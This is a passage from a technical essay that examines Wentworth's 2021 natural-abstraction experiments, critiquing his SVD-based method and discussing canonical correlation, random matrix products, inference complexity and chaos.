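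The reply works for data that come in clumps, as living things often do. It helps little with quantities like hue or human height, which have no gaps. It also weakens the claim from one exact concept to a family of nearly identical ones. Such a family is enough for conversation, but may not be for a powerful AI pursuing a goal, since the AI could look for the cases where two of these concepts differ.

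A commenter on the September update asked whether Wentworth might find human-like concepts only because a human had built both the simulated world and the learner. Wentworth replied that information at a distance, like the conservation of energy, is a property of the world and does not depend on an observer. This is a fair defense of the definition, but the experimenter still chooses which system to simulate, which variables to include and what counts as far away, so the results would need checking against other choices.

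### What would count as failure

A reviewer of the announcement in LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2021 called the project worthy but asked what would count as success or failure. The complaint about success is only partly fair, because Wentworth described the result he hoped for, a thermometer whose readings people recognize, and each of his experiments has an outcome that would support the hypothesis. But he did not say how small a summary must be, how many systems make up "most", or who decides whether a summary matches a human concept.

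The complaint about failure is fair, because Wentworth named no result that would lead him to give up the hypothesis, and most bad results would be easy to explain away. A system with a huge summary could count as one of the exceptions, like the folding cloth. An unfamiliar concept could be one that people have not needed yet, and a learner without the expected summary could fall outside the class of minds that converge.

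In his defense, he was announcing a project to build tools, and it is hard to set thresholds for tools that don't exist yet. But he could have promised to try them first on systems with known answers, such as the box of balls, and then to write down a prediction before each new system. His proposal for the finite-element model came closest to this. He predicted that each singular vector would roughly pick out one object, and a single run on a suitable system could show that to be wrong.

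## The 2021 computation on a 50,000-variable network

On April 15, 2021, nine days after announcing the project, Wentworth published a test of abstractability, the claim that a few numbers can express the information one part of a system contains about distant parts. He had run the test before the announcement. When readers of *Computing Natural Abstractions* asked about the timing, he said he had strongly expected the test to work since at least the previous December, when he gave a talk containing all the ideas.

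Wentworth used a linear-Gaussian network again because finding which states of X lead to the same predictions about Y then takes only standard matrix operations. In general, the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult logic puzzle. He thought such a network should approximate any system with smooth dynamics and small noise, and suggested picturing a solid object whose small chunks push and pull on one another elastically while heat jostles them.

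### A network with distances

In the 2020 network, almost no variables were far apart. For the 2021 network, Wentworth placed the variables as points in a plane and joined them by a Delaunay triangulation, which connects points into triangles so that the circle through any triangle's corners has no other point inside it. The links therefore run between close neighbors. A triangulation has slightly fewer than three links per point, so each variable has about six neighbors on average, about three of them its parents.

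The network had 50,000 variables. A square grid of that many points is about 224 points on a side, so two points chosen at random are typically around a hundred steps apart.

Wentworth drew the weights from a normal distribution with variance 2/3, so some were negative, whereas in 2020 all the weights had been positive. When weights have both signs, influences that arrive by different routes partly cancel.

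Anyone who knows the weights can calculate every covariance exactly. If B is the matrix of weights, I is the identity matrix and each noise term has variance 1, then

Cov(all variables) = (I − B)⁻¹ · ((I − B)⁻¹)ᵀ

The calculation needs no random samples, so the only error comes from rounding.

### Three neighborhoods

Wentworth picked three neighborhoods of about 110 variables each. For neighborhoods 1 and 2, which had 109 and 129 variables, the covariance matrix has 14,061 entries. He computed its SVD, then did the same for neighborhoods 1 and 3. The largest singular values were:

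| Rank | Neighborhoods 1 and 2 | Neighborhoods 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 599,000 | 750,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 122 | 58,800,000,000 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 251,000,000 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 2,239 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 0.00001 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.000005 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.0000000005 | 0.018 |
| 9 | 0.0000000003 | 0.0006 |

(The slides for his talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* reuse the numbers for neighborhoods 1 and 2.)

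To decide which singular values were really above zero, Wentworth compared them with the largest. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, so a singular value around 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest is rounding error. In practice he expected an SVD to lose half of those digits, so he trusted only values above roughly 10⁻⁸ times the largest. He concluded that neighborhoods 1 and 2 shared at most seven numbers, and neighborhoods 1 and 3 at most eight, with about three being likely in both cases.

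He described this as an example from one run of the script. Other runs usually gave similar results, sometimes with two, four or five numbers. The main failures came when the program happened to choose neighborhoods that overlapped or were very close together.

The hypothesis requires one small summary of neighborhood 1 that works for all distant places. If each distant place needed its own three numbers about neighborhood 1, a summary that served all of them would be large. So Wentworth compared the singular vectors, or lists of weights, that the two SVDs gave for neighborhood 1. The top two from one SVD matched the top two from the other with correlations of about 0.996. The next few also had large correlations, and after that the matches faded into noise. Two unrelated lists of 109 random numbers would typically have a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.1, so chance does not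 explain the match.

### Wentworth's checks

The variables on the edge of any neighborhood are an obvious summary of it. They form a Markov blanket, and they are the same whichever distant part of the network is considered. The result would be trivial if the SVD were only finding these edge variables.

To rule this out, Wentworth kept the center of a neighborhood fixed and increased its radius. In a typical run, the number of variables on the edge grew while the number in the summary stayed flat. For comparison, on a regular triangular grid, a neighborhood that reaches six steps from its center has 127 points, with 36 on the edge, and one that reaches twelve steps has 469 points, with 72 on the edge. Both edges are far larger than a summary of three numbers. The check shows that the SVD was finding something other than the edge, but it relies on the same method of counting singular values,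 so any fault in that method affects it too.

Wentworth noted that the constant size might follow from some generalization of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a statistical result linking fixed-size summaries to a particular family of probability distributions. One reader doubted that this would hold in two or three dimensions. Another pointed out that if one of the plane's two dimensions acts as time, only one is left for space, and streams of information moving along a line can't cross. This reader asked whether Wentworth had tried two or three spatial dimensions.

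He answered that the method had worked reasonably well on Erdős–Rényi graphs, which link every pair of variables with the same probability and fit naturally only into a space of many dimensions. He expected it to work better in ordinary space. That is plausible, but running the method on a triangulated volume would have tested it directly.

The results on Erdős–Rényi graphs were weaker. The summaries had about 10 or 12 numbers instead of two to four, and their agreement across pairs was "hit-and-miss". Wentworth was surprised that the results were even this good, because no two variables in such a graph are far apart. With 50,000 variables and six links each, a typical distance is about six steps. He also thought such graphs were a poor model of the physical world, where influences mostly pass through things in between. He argued that even social networks and the networks of chemicals in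 a cell form clusters.

For his remaining check, he set the weights at the sudden change he had seen in 2020, because summaries on either side of it are small for uninteresting reasons. He reasoned that if a system abstracts well at that boundary, it should abstract well everywhere.

A rough estimate supports his choice of boundary. It considers a variable with three parents of equal variance and ignores the variable's own noise. Weights with variance 2/3 typically make its standard deviation about 18% larger than theirs if the parents are independent, and about 25% smaller if they are perfectly correlated. The real network lies in between, so growth and decay are close to balanced.

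The step from "at the boundary" to "everywhere" is weaker, because systems differ in more than connection strength. A cable with 100 separate wires is also a linear-Gaussian network. If each wire carries its own signal with little noise, the two ends of the cable share 100 numbers, and strengthening all the connections does not merge them into one because the wires never mix. One commenter made a related point about designed systems, where engineers often keep noise low and remove redundancy. The experiment is therefore evidence about networks whose connections mix signals at random.

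### Covariance is not information

The singular values in the table measure covariance, but the hypothesis is about information. This difference does not matter for singular values that are exactly zero, because rescaling the variables never changes the rank of a covariance matrix.

But the values in the table fall steadily until they are lost in rounding error. The exact rank can be as large as the number of variables in the smallest set separating the two neighborhoods, and with random weights there is no obvious reason for it to be much smaller. For a network on a plane, it could be in the dozens. So the finding is that the fourth and later values are small, which, as noted earlier, doesn't mean that they carry little information.

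Suppose two neighborhoods share two independent quantities. The large one has a standard deviation of a million in both neighborhoods and a correlation of 0.1 between them. The small one has a standard deviation of 1 in both and a correlation of 0.99. For a pair of normal variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| | Covariance | Mutual information |
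|---|---|---|
| Large quantity | 100,000,000,000 | 0.005 nats |
| Small quantity | 0.99 | 1.96 nats |

The small quantity carries about 390 times as much information as the other. But its singular value is only about 10⁻¹¹ of the largest, so someone applying Wentworth's rule would discard it as rounding error and keep the other quantity, which is nearly useless.

Statisticians have had a measure without this problem since 1936, when Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation analysis. One of his examples was a set of schoolchildren's scores in reading and arithmetic. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, explain the method in three steps:

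1. Find the weighted sum of the X variables and the weighted sum of the Y variables that have the highest possible correlation with each other. That correlation is the first canonical correlation.
2. Find the next most correlated pair of sums, using only sums that are uncorrelated with those already found.
3. Continue until one side runs out of variables.

In practice a single SVD does all of this. If Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices inside the two neighborhoods and C is the one between them, the canonical correlations are the singular values of

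Σ_X^(−1/2) · C · Σ_Y^(−1/2)

The outer factors carry out the rescaling described earlier. For jointly normal variables, the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … also give the total mutual information:

I(X; Y) = −½ · [ln(1 − ρ₁²) + ln(1 − ρ₂²) + …]

*Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) shows that mutual information stays the same under any invertible linear change of variables on either side. For example, it is the same whether a gear's speed is measured in degrees or radians per second.

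*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a worked example with two variables on each side. The largest entry in the raw covariance matrix is 1.5, but the strongest canonical correlation is only about 0.61, because one of the two variables in that entry has a variance of 9.

### Differences of scale in the 2021 network

Wentworth's numbers show that the variables in his network did not all have similar variances, so differences of scale can't be assumed harmless. The covariance of two quantities can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. A singular value of 750 billion therefore requires quantities in neighborhoods 1 and 3 whose standard deviations multiply to at least 750 billion, or about 866,000 each if they are equal. If each variable's own noise had a standard deviation near 1, the network had amplified it enormously.

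Because of how the weights are drawn, variables in different places can end up on very different scales. Averaged over all possible draws, a variable's variance is 1 plus two-thirds of the total variance of its parents. With three parents, the average variance roughly doubles in each generation. A few extreme draws account for much of that average, so variance grows more slowly in a typical network, but the differences in scale can still be large. The largest singular value for neighborhoods 1 and 3 is more than a million times the one for neighborhoods 1 and 2, even though both pairs include neighborhood 1.

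Growth of this kind can hide a number that two places share. Suppose two separate chains each have 100 steps. Each variable is 2 times the previous one in the first chain and 1.5 times the previous one in the second, plus fresh noise of variance 1. Let X be the two starting variables, each with variance 1, and Y the two final ones.

| Weight | Covariance of start and end | Correlation | Mutual information |
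|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 0.87 | 0.69 nats |
| 1.5 | 4.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.75 | 0.41 nats |

X and Y share two numbers, but the smaller covariance is only about 3 × 10⁻¹³ times the larger. Wentworth's rule would therefore count only one number and lose over a third of the information.

The true summaries in his network could therefore be larger than three numbers, or smaller if some of the large covariances belong to weak correlations. The singular values alone aren't enough to tell, because canonical correlations also depend on the covariances inside each neighborhood. Wentworth could have computed those from the same weights, though with variances this uneven he might have needed more than 16 digits of precision, or a network that rescales each variable as it is computed.

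The match of 0.996 between the two summaries has a similar weakness. Raw singular vectors lean toward whichever variables have the largest variance, regardless of what the distant neighborhood depends on. Suppose neighborhood 1 has just two independent variables, X₁ with a standard deviation of 1,000 and X₂ with a standard deviation of 1, and two distant variables depend on them as follows:

- Y = 0.001 · X₁ + X₂ + noise
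- Y′ = 0.001 · X₁ − X₂ + noise

X₁ and X₂ have covariances of 1,000 and 1 with Y, and 1,000 and −1 with Y′. The two singular vectors are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.999998. But the summaries needed for Y and Y′ are 0.001 · X₁ + X₂ and 0.001 · X₁ − X₂, which are independent of each other.

Nothing shows that Wentworth's network behaved like this example, and its summaries may have agreed well. To find out, he would have had to correct the weights for the covariances inside neighborhood 1, then measure the correlation between the summaries instead of between their lists of weights.

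Canonical correlations fix the problem of scale within each neighborhood, but they still depend on which variables an experimenter puts on each side. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of the research program, illustrates this with two particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative. Each position gives information about the other. The particles' center of mass and the distance between them describe the system equally well, but neither gives information about the other. Similarly, two normal variables with equal variances and a correlation of 0.99 share 1.96 nats of information, but their sum and difference share none. Position gives a natural way to group variables in a network on a plane, but in many other systems someone has to choose the grouping.

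### Products of random matrices

Wentworth attributes the small summaries to noise that wipes out detail between X and Y. Raw covariance tests this poorly, because noise that reaches Y but not X has no effect on their covariance. In a chain of ten steps with a weight of 1 and a starting variance of 1, the covariance between the start and the end, and therefore its singular value, is 1 however large the noise is. The correlation is 0.30 if each noise term has variance 1 and 0.03 if each has variance 100, so the extra noise destroys nearly all the information.

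Much of the steep fall in the table must therefore have another cause, probably the repeated multiplication of random weights. If a network is arranged in layers of N variables, and a random N × N matrix turns each layer into the next, then the total effect of the first layer on the layer M steps later is the product of M random matrices.

Akemann and Ipsen (2015), in *Recent exact and asymptotic results for products of independent random matrices*, review what happens as M grows. By a theorem of Oseledec, each singular value of the product eventually grows or shrinks exponentially at its own rate, called a Lyapunov exponent. If the rates differ, the ratios between the singular values also grow exponentially, and the largest leaves the others far behind. When the entries of the matrices are independent normal variables with variance 1, the rates are

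λₙ = ½ ln 2 + ½ ψ(n/2), for n = 1, 2, …, N

where ψ is the digamma function, a standard function that for large inputs is close to the natural logarithm. The singular values of the product are then roughly e^(Mλₙ). For matrices with ten rows and ten columns, this gives the following typical values:

| Matrices multiplied | 2nd value ÷ largest | 3rd value ÷ largest | Values above 10⁻⁸ of the largest |
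|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.000004 | 3 |
| 200 | 0.000008 | 10⁻¹¹ | 2 |
| 400 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻²² | 1 |

Individual products vary a good deal around these figures. A product of 100 matrices would typically pass Wentworth's test with a count of three, the same as in his network, but the match is partly luck because the choice of ten variables per layer was arbitrary.

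If the layers have no noise, someone who knows the last layer can calculate the first exactly, because random matrices of this kind are almost always invertible. All ten canonical correlations then equal 1, and the correct summary contains ten numbers. Three would still seem to be enough based on the raw singular values, so a long chain of random steps can appear to abstract well even when it has lost no information.

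Adding noise makes part of the loss real, because a signal that shrinks at each step eventually falls below the noise. A signal that grows stays readable, as in the chains with weights of 2 and 1.5. The number of canonical correlations that survive a long distance therefore depends mainly on how many directions grow. The hypothesis concerns this number, but Wentworth's method measures the raw count, which depends on how much faster the leading directions grow than the rest.

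It isn't clear how much of his result these theorems explain, because they assume independent matrices that connect every variable in one layer to every variable in the next, and his network connected only close neighbors. Width also matters. *Lyapunov exponents for products of truncated orthogonal matrices* (2025) notes that when the size and number of the matrices both grow, their ratio matters for the fine pattern of singular values. If one treats Wentworth's network as 100 layers of 200 variables, the same formula puts about 60 singular values above his cutoff. But a neighborhood of 110 variables touches only a small part of such a network, so neither 60 nor three is a real prediction.

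The spreading is not inevitable either. *Lyapunov exponents and eigenvalues of products of random matrices* (2016) discusses the conditions under which the rates differ. Rotations, for example, do not stretch or shrink anything, so all the singular values of any product of rotations equal 1.

The Erdős–Rényi graphs had larger summaries, which fits the matrix explanation because their paths of about six steps involve few multiplications. This result fits Wentworth's explanation equally well, because less noise accumulates over short paths. Changing the amount of noise would distinguish the two explanations. If noise makes the summaries small, the number of substantial canonical correlations should fall as the noise between the neighborhoods increases, even though the raw singular values hardly change.

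### Looking inside a single neighborhood

One reader asked whether the distant neighborhood was necessary, guessing that principal component analysis (PCA) on neighborhood 1 alone would give nearly the same summary as the SVD. PCA finds the weighted sums of a single group of variables that have the greatest variance. The main component might be roughly an average over the neighborhood, and the next one the difference between its top and bottom. Such a match would be somewhat at odds with Wentworth's account, in which noise outside the neighborhood removes the details.

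Wentworth thought PCA should work if the neighborhood is large enough to contain several far-apart chunks. Noise then removes most of the detail between chunks, and whatever information survives inside the neighborhood is also likely to survive beyond it. The reader agreed, but was thinking of small neighborhoods, where PCA would probably return a mixture of the information that matters outside and the neighborhood's internal dynamics. The reader suggested comparing how many numbers each method needs, to measure how much internal detail an abstraction can discard, but neither of them reported trying it.

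In the earlier gear example, PCA gives the correct summary, X₁ + 2X₂, when both atoms are equally noisy, because the main component has weights in the ratio 1 to 2. When the second atom's noise has a variance of 4, the correct summary becomes 2X₁ + X₂, but PCA puts even more weight on the second atom, in a ratio of about 1 to 3.3, because noise adds to that atom's variance.

Karakasis and Saad describe a case from mobile phone networks. Two neighboring base stations each receive strong signals from nearby users and weak signals from people near the border between them. Only the weak signals reach both stations, so any method that ranks signals by power, such as PCA at a single station, discards the ones the stations share. The covariance between the two stations works better, because a signal that reaches only one of them contributes nothing to it. The distant neighborhood therefore helps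 identify the shared signals, at least when the local activity is strong.

### What a random network leaves out

A reader also pointed out in the comments that optimized systems, such as a thermostat that adjusts the heating to keep a room at a steady temperature, contain many carefully tuned relationships that random weights would almost never produce. The reader suggested adding such relationships by choosing some of the weights to hold a distant variable near zero. Wentworth expected optimization to help. He argued that if an optimizer's objective depends on some function of X, the optimizer will adjust the system so that information about that function is available wherever it is needed. He said he had not yet worked out all the mathematics.

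The thermostat example suggests that shaping a system can weaken or strengthen the relationships between its variables. A good thermostat makes the room's temperature nearly independent of the weather outside, but it also makes the heater's fuel consumption reflect the weather more closely. Because the network's weights are random, it can't show which effect is more common in systems that people or evolution have shaped.

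Like the 2020 network, this one couldn't test human-compatibility. One reader, who summarized the post for an alignment research newsletter, thought the small covariance rank supported abstractability but pointed out that people have no good concepts for parts of a random network. Even a perfect calculation would have produced a list of 109 weights with nothing to compare it to. With a simulated gearbox, anyone could have checked whether the weights added up to the rotation of a gear.

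## Why the method did not extend to realistic systems

Wentworth had hoped to extend his linear method to more complicated systems by treating them as approximately linear. In the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he wrote that this plan had run into "a brick wall" sooner than he expected.

When Wentworth announced the project in April 2021, he already knew that an exact calculation takes too long. The update adds that the result takes too much space to write down. Linear approximations were supposed to get around both problems, but he came to believe that they can't show which information a chaotic system destroys, and this stopped him from extending the method.

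### The time an exact calculation takes

Finding a summary of X from the definition means working out what each state of X predicts about a distant Y. That requires a sum over the variables Z in between:

P(Y | X) = the sum, over every state of Z, of P(Z | X) · P(Y | Z)

If Z consists of 50 yes-or-no variables, the sum has about 10¹⁵ terms. With 300 variables, it has about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For continuous variables, the sum becomes an integral with one dimension per variable.

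Linear-Gaussian networks avoid the sum. For example, if Z = 2X + noise and Y = 3Z + noise, where each noise term has variance 1, substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 6X plus noise of variance 10. This eliminates Z without listing its values. For 50,000 variables, the same substitution done with matrices takes at most around 10¹⁴ arithmetic steps, which an ordinary computer can finish in hours. Listing the states of 50,000 yes-or-no variables would take about 10¹⁵⁰⁵¹ steps.

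No similar shortcut is known for Bayes nets in general. Suppose a logic formula is true for some combinations of heads and tails in 100 fair coin flips. A Bayes net can represent the formula with one variable for each "and", "or" and "not", ending in a variable Y that is 1 when the whole formula is true. The probability that Y = 1 is the number of combinations that make the formula true, divided by 2¹⁰⁰, so calculating it exactly is equivalent to counting those combinations.

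Counting problems of this kind make up the class #P. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* explains that solving a problem in #P means finding how many solutions there are, rather than only whether one exists, as in the better-known class NP. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in #P. Such a method would also quickly solve every problem in NP and many others, so few researchers expect anyone to find one.

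That theorem concerns the worst case, and a physical simulation may be much easier. Wentworth had written in April that the problem might still be manageable in practice, though it would need heuristics and approximations from the start. He also told a reader of the update that the hard version puts no restrictions on the network or on the variables chosen. One reader of the April post suggested training a neural network to generate realistic inputs and then studying how small changes to them spread. Someone replied that this couldn't work every time, because it meant solving the #P-hard part of the problem directly, but that it would solve a lot of problems if it worked well in practice.

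Some networks are easy to calculate with, such as a chain of 100 yes-or-no variables in which each depends only on the one before. The brute-force sum has about 10²⁹ terms, but one can calculate the probabilities for the second variable, use those for the third, and so on, which takes about a hundred tiny calculations. *When Are Results from Computational Complexity Not Too Coarse?* uses Bayes nets to illustrate that a problem can be exponential in the worst case and still be easy for most of its inputs. Easy networks differ from hard ones in their treewidth, which is roughly the number of variables that a calculation has to keep track of at once. A chain has a treewidth of 1. For a fixed treewidth, the time grows only moderately with the size of the network.

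Methods that rely on low treewidth don't help much with solid objects. A square grid of 50,000 points has a treewidth of about 224, the length of one side, so an exact calculation with yes-or-no variables could need tables of around 10⁶⁷ entries. A cube with the same number of points is worse, because each cross-section has over a thousand points. Exact methods still can't handle the networks that look most like physical space unless those networks have some further structure, such as linear relationships and normally distributed variables.

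Approximation is the obvious alternative, and one reader of the update recommended software that estimates the number of solutions to a logic formula. But approximation is also hard in general. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* describes Roth's proof that even estimating the probabilities to within a fixed percentage is #P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in #P. It also describes a fast randomized method by Dagum and Luby that works when no conditional probability in the network is too close to zero.

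This condition holds in a network where every variable is noisy. It fails in a simulation that follows exact laws of motion, because each state has only one possible successor and every other state has probability zero. This is a difficulty for a theory of abstraction, because its best examples of information that persists are conserved quantities, which come from exact laws.

### The space the answer takes

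Even with unlimited time, someone would need a way to write the answer down. In Wentworth's example of a wooden chair, X is a group of small patches of wood in one part and Y is another group elsewhere. If Y has 100 patches and each can be in 10 states, a full probability table for Y has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. The summary depends on how that table changes with X, so it requires a separate table for every state of X. If X also has 100 patches, the tables have 10²⁰⁰ entries in total.

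Normal variables also avoid this problem, because a joint distribution over 100 of them needs only 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances.

Wentworth thought that restricting the method to small systems would not solve the problem, because abstraction is about large ones. But he was confident that more compact forms exist, since people store their abstractions in brains that don't have exponential amounts of space. This is good evidence that compact approximations exist for the things people think about, but weaker evidence for a compact exact form, because nobody's idea of a chair gives correct probabilities for patches of wood.

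The figure of 10¹⁰⁰ applies only to an explicit table. A Bayes net is a more compact way to write down a distribution. If each of the 100 patches has three parents, the network needs 10,000 numbers per patch, or a million in all. But removing the patches in between by summing over them makes patches that were linked only through them depend directly on each other, and the network can lose the sparse structure that made it compact.

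An experimenter can also study P(Y | X) without writing it down, by running a simulation many times from the same X and recording Y. One reader suggested analyzing neural networks in a similar way, by training a generator to produce plausible activity in one part of the network given the activity in another. Samples are enough to check a proposed summary. For a box of balls, an experimenter could start many runs from two very different arrangements with the same energy and see whether the later statistics differ. But somebody must first propose energy as the summary, and Wentworth wanted a program that would find the summary by itself.

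Small systems could have been useful here too, by providing known answers for testing approximate methods for nonlinear systems. A system of 20 yes-or-no variables has only about a million states, so a computer can calculate everything exactly, although the system is too small to have parts that are very far apart.

### What survives in a box of balls

In March 2021, a few weeks before announcing the project, Wentworth used his example of balls bouncing in a box to explain why he expected chaos to produce small summaries. Suppose the balls are lined up ten diameters apart, and someone aims the first one along the line with a tiny error in the angle. It hits the second ball slightly off-center, which sends that ball off with an error roughly ten times as large, and the same happens at each later collision. After six collisions, an initial error of a millionth of a radian has grown enough that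 the next ball misses its target.

Philosophers and physicists call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the popular version, in which a butterfly in Argentina causes a tornado in Texas three weeks later. In the box, sensitive dependence soon makes the positions and velocities of the balls unpredictable. But the total energy remains just as predictable, because collisions never change it. Energy known to within 1% at the start is still known to within 1% after a million collisions. The number of balls and the volume of the box, the other two numbers in the summary, also stay the same.

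The laws of motion are exact and reversible, so a perfect record of the balls' later state would determine where they started, which seems to conflict with this argument. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan said that if tiny differences at the start have huge effects later, then the balls' later state is in a sense a very good measurement of their initial state, and he asked why anyone inside a deterministic world should be uncertain about it. Wentworth answered that rulers and eyes have limited precision, and that a person has too few atoms to encode the states of all the atoms elsewhere. The information still exists, but it moves out of the digits that anyone can measure. If an observer sees only the first ten binary digits of a quantity, those digits might depend on the first eleven digits one step earlier, the first twelve two steps earlier, and so on.

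Chaos therefore destroys information only for an observer with limited precision, or in a system with some noise. If X is the exact state of every ball, then X determines Y forever, and a summary that keeps all the relevant information has to keep everything. The three-number summary appears only if X is a measurement with finite precision, so a program to find it would need the measurement precision as an input. For the balls, any realistic precision eventually gives the same summary, though greater precision delays it.

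The argument also doesn't establish that summaries are small. Wentworth pointed out that a summary of a mole of variables (about 6 × 10²³) would be useless if it were only ten million variables shorter, and he considered its size an empirical question. Some systems conserve many quantities. A row of 100 balls joined by ideal springs, for example, has 100 patterns of vibration, each of which keeps its own energy forever. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's announcement of the project, offers early scientists' study of a sled on a slope as evidence that real systems are usually simpler. Billions of things might affect the sled's speed, but controlling perhaps a dozen is enough to get the same speed every time. The example is encouraging, but science probably makes most progress on systems where controlling a few variables is enough, so it is hard to tell how typical such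 systems are.

Readers raised cases that seem to fall outside the chaos argument. One mentioned genes, which persist because cells copy them accurately, and property, which persists because people lock their doors. Another asked about describing a document as "humorous" or "accurate". A historian may call an old text accurate even if all evidence about the event it describes has disappeared and its accuracy no longer has any predictable physical effect. Wentworth agreed that chaos in physical systems does not explain every human abstraction, but thought that information at a distance would still cover these cases once the model included people's beliefs about their own beliefs.

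### Two systems with the same slope

Wentworth's plan for chaotic systems relied on Lyapunov exponents, the average exponential rates at which small differences grow or shrink. Near any one state, the effect of a small change is approximately linear, so he could use his existing matrix methods to calculate how fast it grows. He hoped these rates would show which information survives, at least for some fairly simple chaotic systems.

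He gave up on this because a chaotic system keeps returning close to states it has already visited, and the path back usually leads far outside any small region. An analysis confined to the region can show nearby trajectories separating, but not whether they later fold back and mix. He concluded that chaos is "inherently nonlocal" and that the approach could not work, though he noted that local analysis can still show how quickly trajectories separate.

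Two simple systems, which are not from Wentworth's posts, show what he meant. Each starts with a number between 0 and 1. The first doubles the number at every step. The second also doubles it but then keeps only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 becomes 1.4 and then 0.4. This second system is called doubling modulo 1, and its number can be pictured as a point moving around a circle. Except at the jump from 1 back to 0, a small change to the number doubles at each step in both systems. They therefore have the same linear approximation and the same Lyapunov exponent, ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

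Suppose someone knows the starting number to within an interval of width 0.001.

| Steps | Width of the interval | Full range on the line | Full range on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 32 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.512 | 512 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.024 | 1,024 | 1 |

On the line, the interval always covers a thousandth of the possible range, so the prediction is as precise relative to that range after ten steps as at the start. On the circle, the interval covers the whole circle by the tenth step, and the measurement no longer helps to predict the position. For example, starting numbers of 0.3000 and 0.3007 lead to about 307.2 and 307.9 on the line, but to 0.20 and 0.92 on the circle.

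Dividing the final number on the line by 1,024 recovers the starting number, but on the circle 1,024 different starting points lead to each final point, so the final point alone does not identify the start. In binary, doubling shifts every digit one place to the left, and the circle then discards the digit that crosses the binary point. Wentworth describes chaos in much the same way in the interview.

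A commenter on his March post had made a similar point using a colony of 1,000 cells that doubles every hour. If the initial count is off by 1%, the error after ten hours is about ten times the original population, but it is still 1% of the current population. The commenter suggested that a quantity whose relative error stays bounded could be a useful abstraction. The growth of errors therefore doesn't by itself show that information disappears. In these examples, it disappears when the errors grow to span the full range of possible values.

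### Following the whole trajectory

The two systems support Wentworth's conclusion about small regions and extend it, because the Lyapunov exponents are the same however long one follows the trajectories. The exponents don't show that one system is confined to a limited range and the other isn't, but an experimenter usually knows this in advance. In the box, the walls limit the positions of the balls and the conserved energy limits their speeds.

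Standard methods for calculating Lyapunov exponents also use more than one small region. They linearize the system at every step along a long trajectory and multiply the resulting matrices, rescaling as they go so that the numbers don't overflow. The calculation works however often the trajectory loops back. For 100 balls on a table, the state has 400 numbers and each matrix is 400 by 400, which an ordinary computer can easily handle.

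These exponents contain information about conserved quantities because if two slightly different starting states differ in a conserved quantity, such as energy, that difference never grows or shrinks. Under ordinary conditions, each independent conserved quantity that varies smoothly with the state therefore produces at least one exponent of zero, so the number of zeros is an upper limit on the number of such quantities. If a box of 100 balls has 400 exponents and only two are zero, the system has at most two conserved quantities of this kind.

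The limit can be too high. A bead that slides without friction around a ring keeps its speed forever, but someone who knows that speed to within 0.001 laps per second cannot tell where the bead is after 1,000 seconds. The error in its position grows steadily instead of exponentially, so both exponents are zero even though only the speed remains predictable. The balls in the box have an extra zero exponent for a different reason. A copy of the system that runs a millisecond ahead will always be a millisecond ahead, so the difference between the two neither grows nor shrinks on average.

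The exponents can also miss lasting information. If a wall divides the box in two, a ball on the left stays on the left, so its side remains useful information forever. But nudging the ball slightly doesn't change its side, so no linear approximation captures this. Of the three quantities that summarize the gas, the calculation would find energy, could find volume only if the experimenter included it as a variable, and would miss the number of balls, because that number can't change by a small amount.

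Finding a zero singular value also does not give a formula for the conserved quantity. In a linear system, one list of weights describes a conserved quantity in every state. The energy of identical balls, however, depends on their squared speeds, so the effect of a small change in one ball's velocity depends on how fast that ball is already moving. The linear approximation therefore gives a different list of weights at each moment, and the experimenter would have to combine these lists into a single function. This is possible in principle, by adding up small changes along a path from one state to another, but it is much harder than taking one SVD. It also covers only distance in time. To learn what can be inferred from one side of a solid object about the other side at the same moment, the experimenter would still need to track how noise spreads through space.

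Wentworth's argument rules out recovering a chaotic system's summary from one small linear patch, but nobody proved that methods combining many patches would fail. He described his own argument as a hand-wavy intuition, and the update gives no simulation in which the approach broke down. He dropped it because he judged that his limited time was better spent elsewhere. He may well have been right, since a count of zeros would have been only a small step toward a program that outputs abstractions.

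It is less clear that Wentworth had to deal with chaos so early. In April he had written that the linear method should work directly on systems where noise stays small, mainly those with friction in most of their moving parts, such as gearboxes and many other everyday machines. A reader of the update objected that many useful systems aren't chaotic and that there were intermediate cases to explore, such as linear systems with feedback. The same reader argued that chaos needs feedback and so can't arise in a Bayes net, which has no loops. Wentworth replied that a Bayes net can represent a chaotic system if the same pattern repeats over time. This answers the point about loops, because each moment gets its own variables and the arrows only run forward in time, but it doesn't explain why the experiments couldn't have continued on machines with friction.

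Wentworth made chaos central because he thought it explained most abstraction in practice, so a method that couldn't handle it would miss the main cases. Without linear approximations, he saw no other promising experiment to run, and he returned to what he called "glacially slow theorizing". He looked for a compact way to represent abstractions in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that already describes chaotic systems such as gases using a few conserved quantities. When a reader asked what programming language and computing power the eventual experiments would need, he said he would post those details later, and that writing the code would take far less time than the theory.

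## The theorems meant to make computation feasible

Statistical mechanics combines a gas's conserved quantities with a short formula for the probability of each arrangement of molecules given those quantities. In 2021 Wentworth looked for general versions of both. He hoped the Telephone Theorem would narrow down which quantities a program has to find, and that a generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem would supply the formula.

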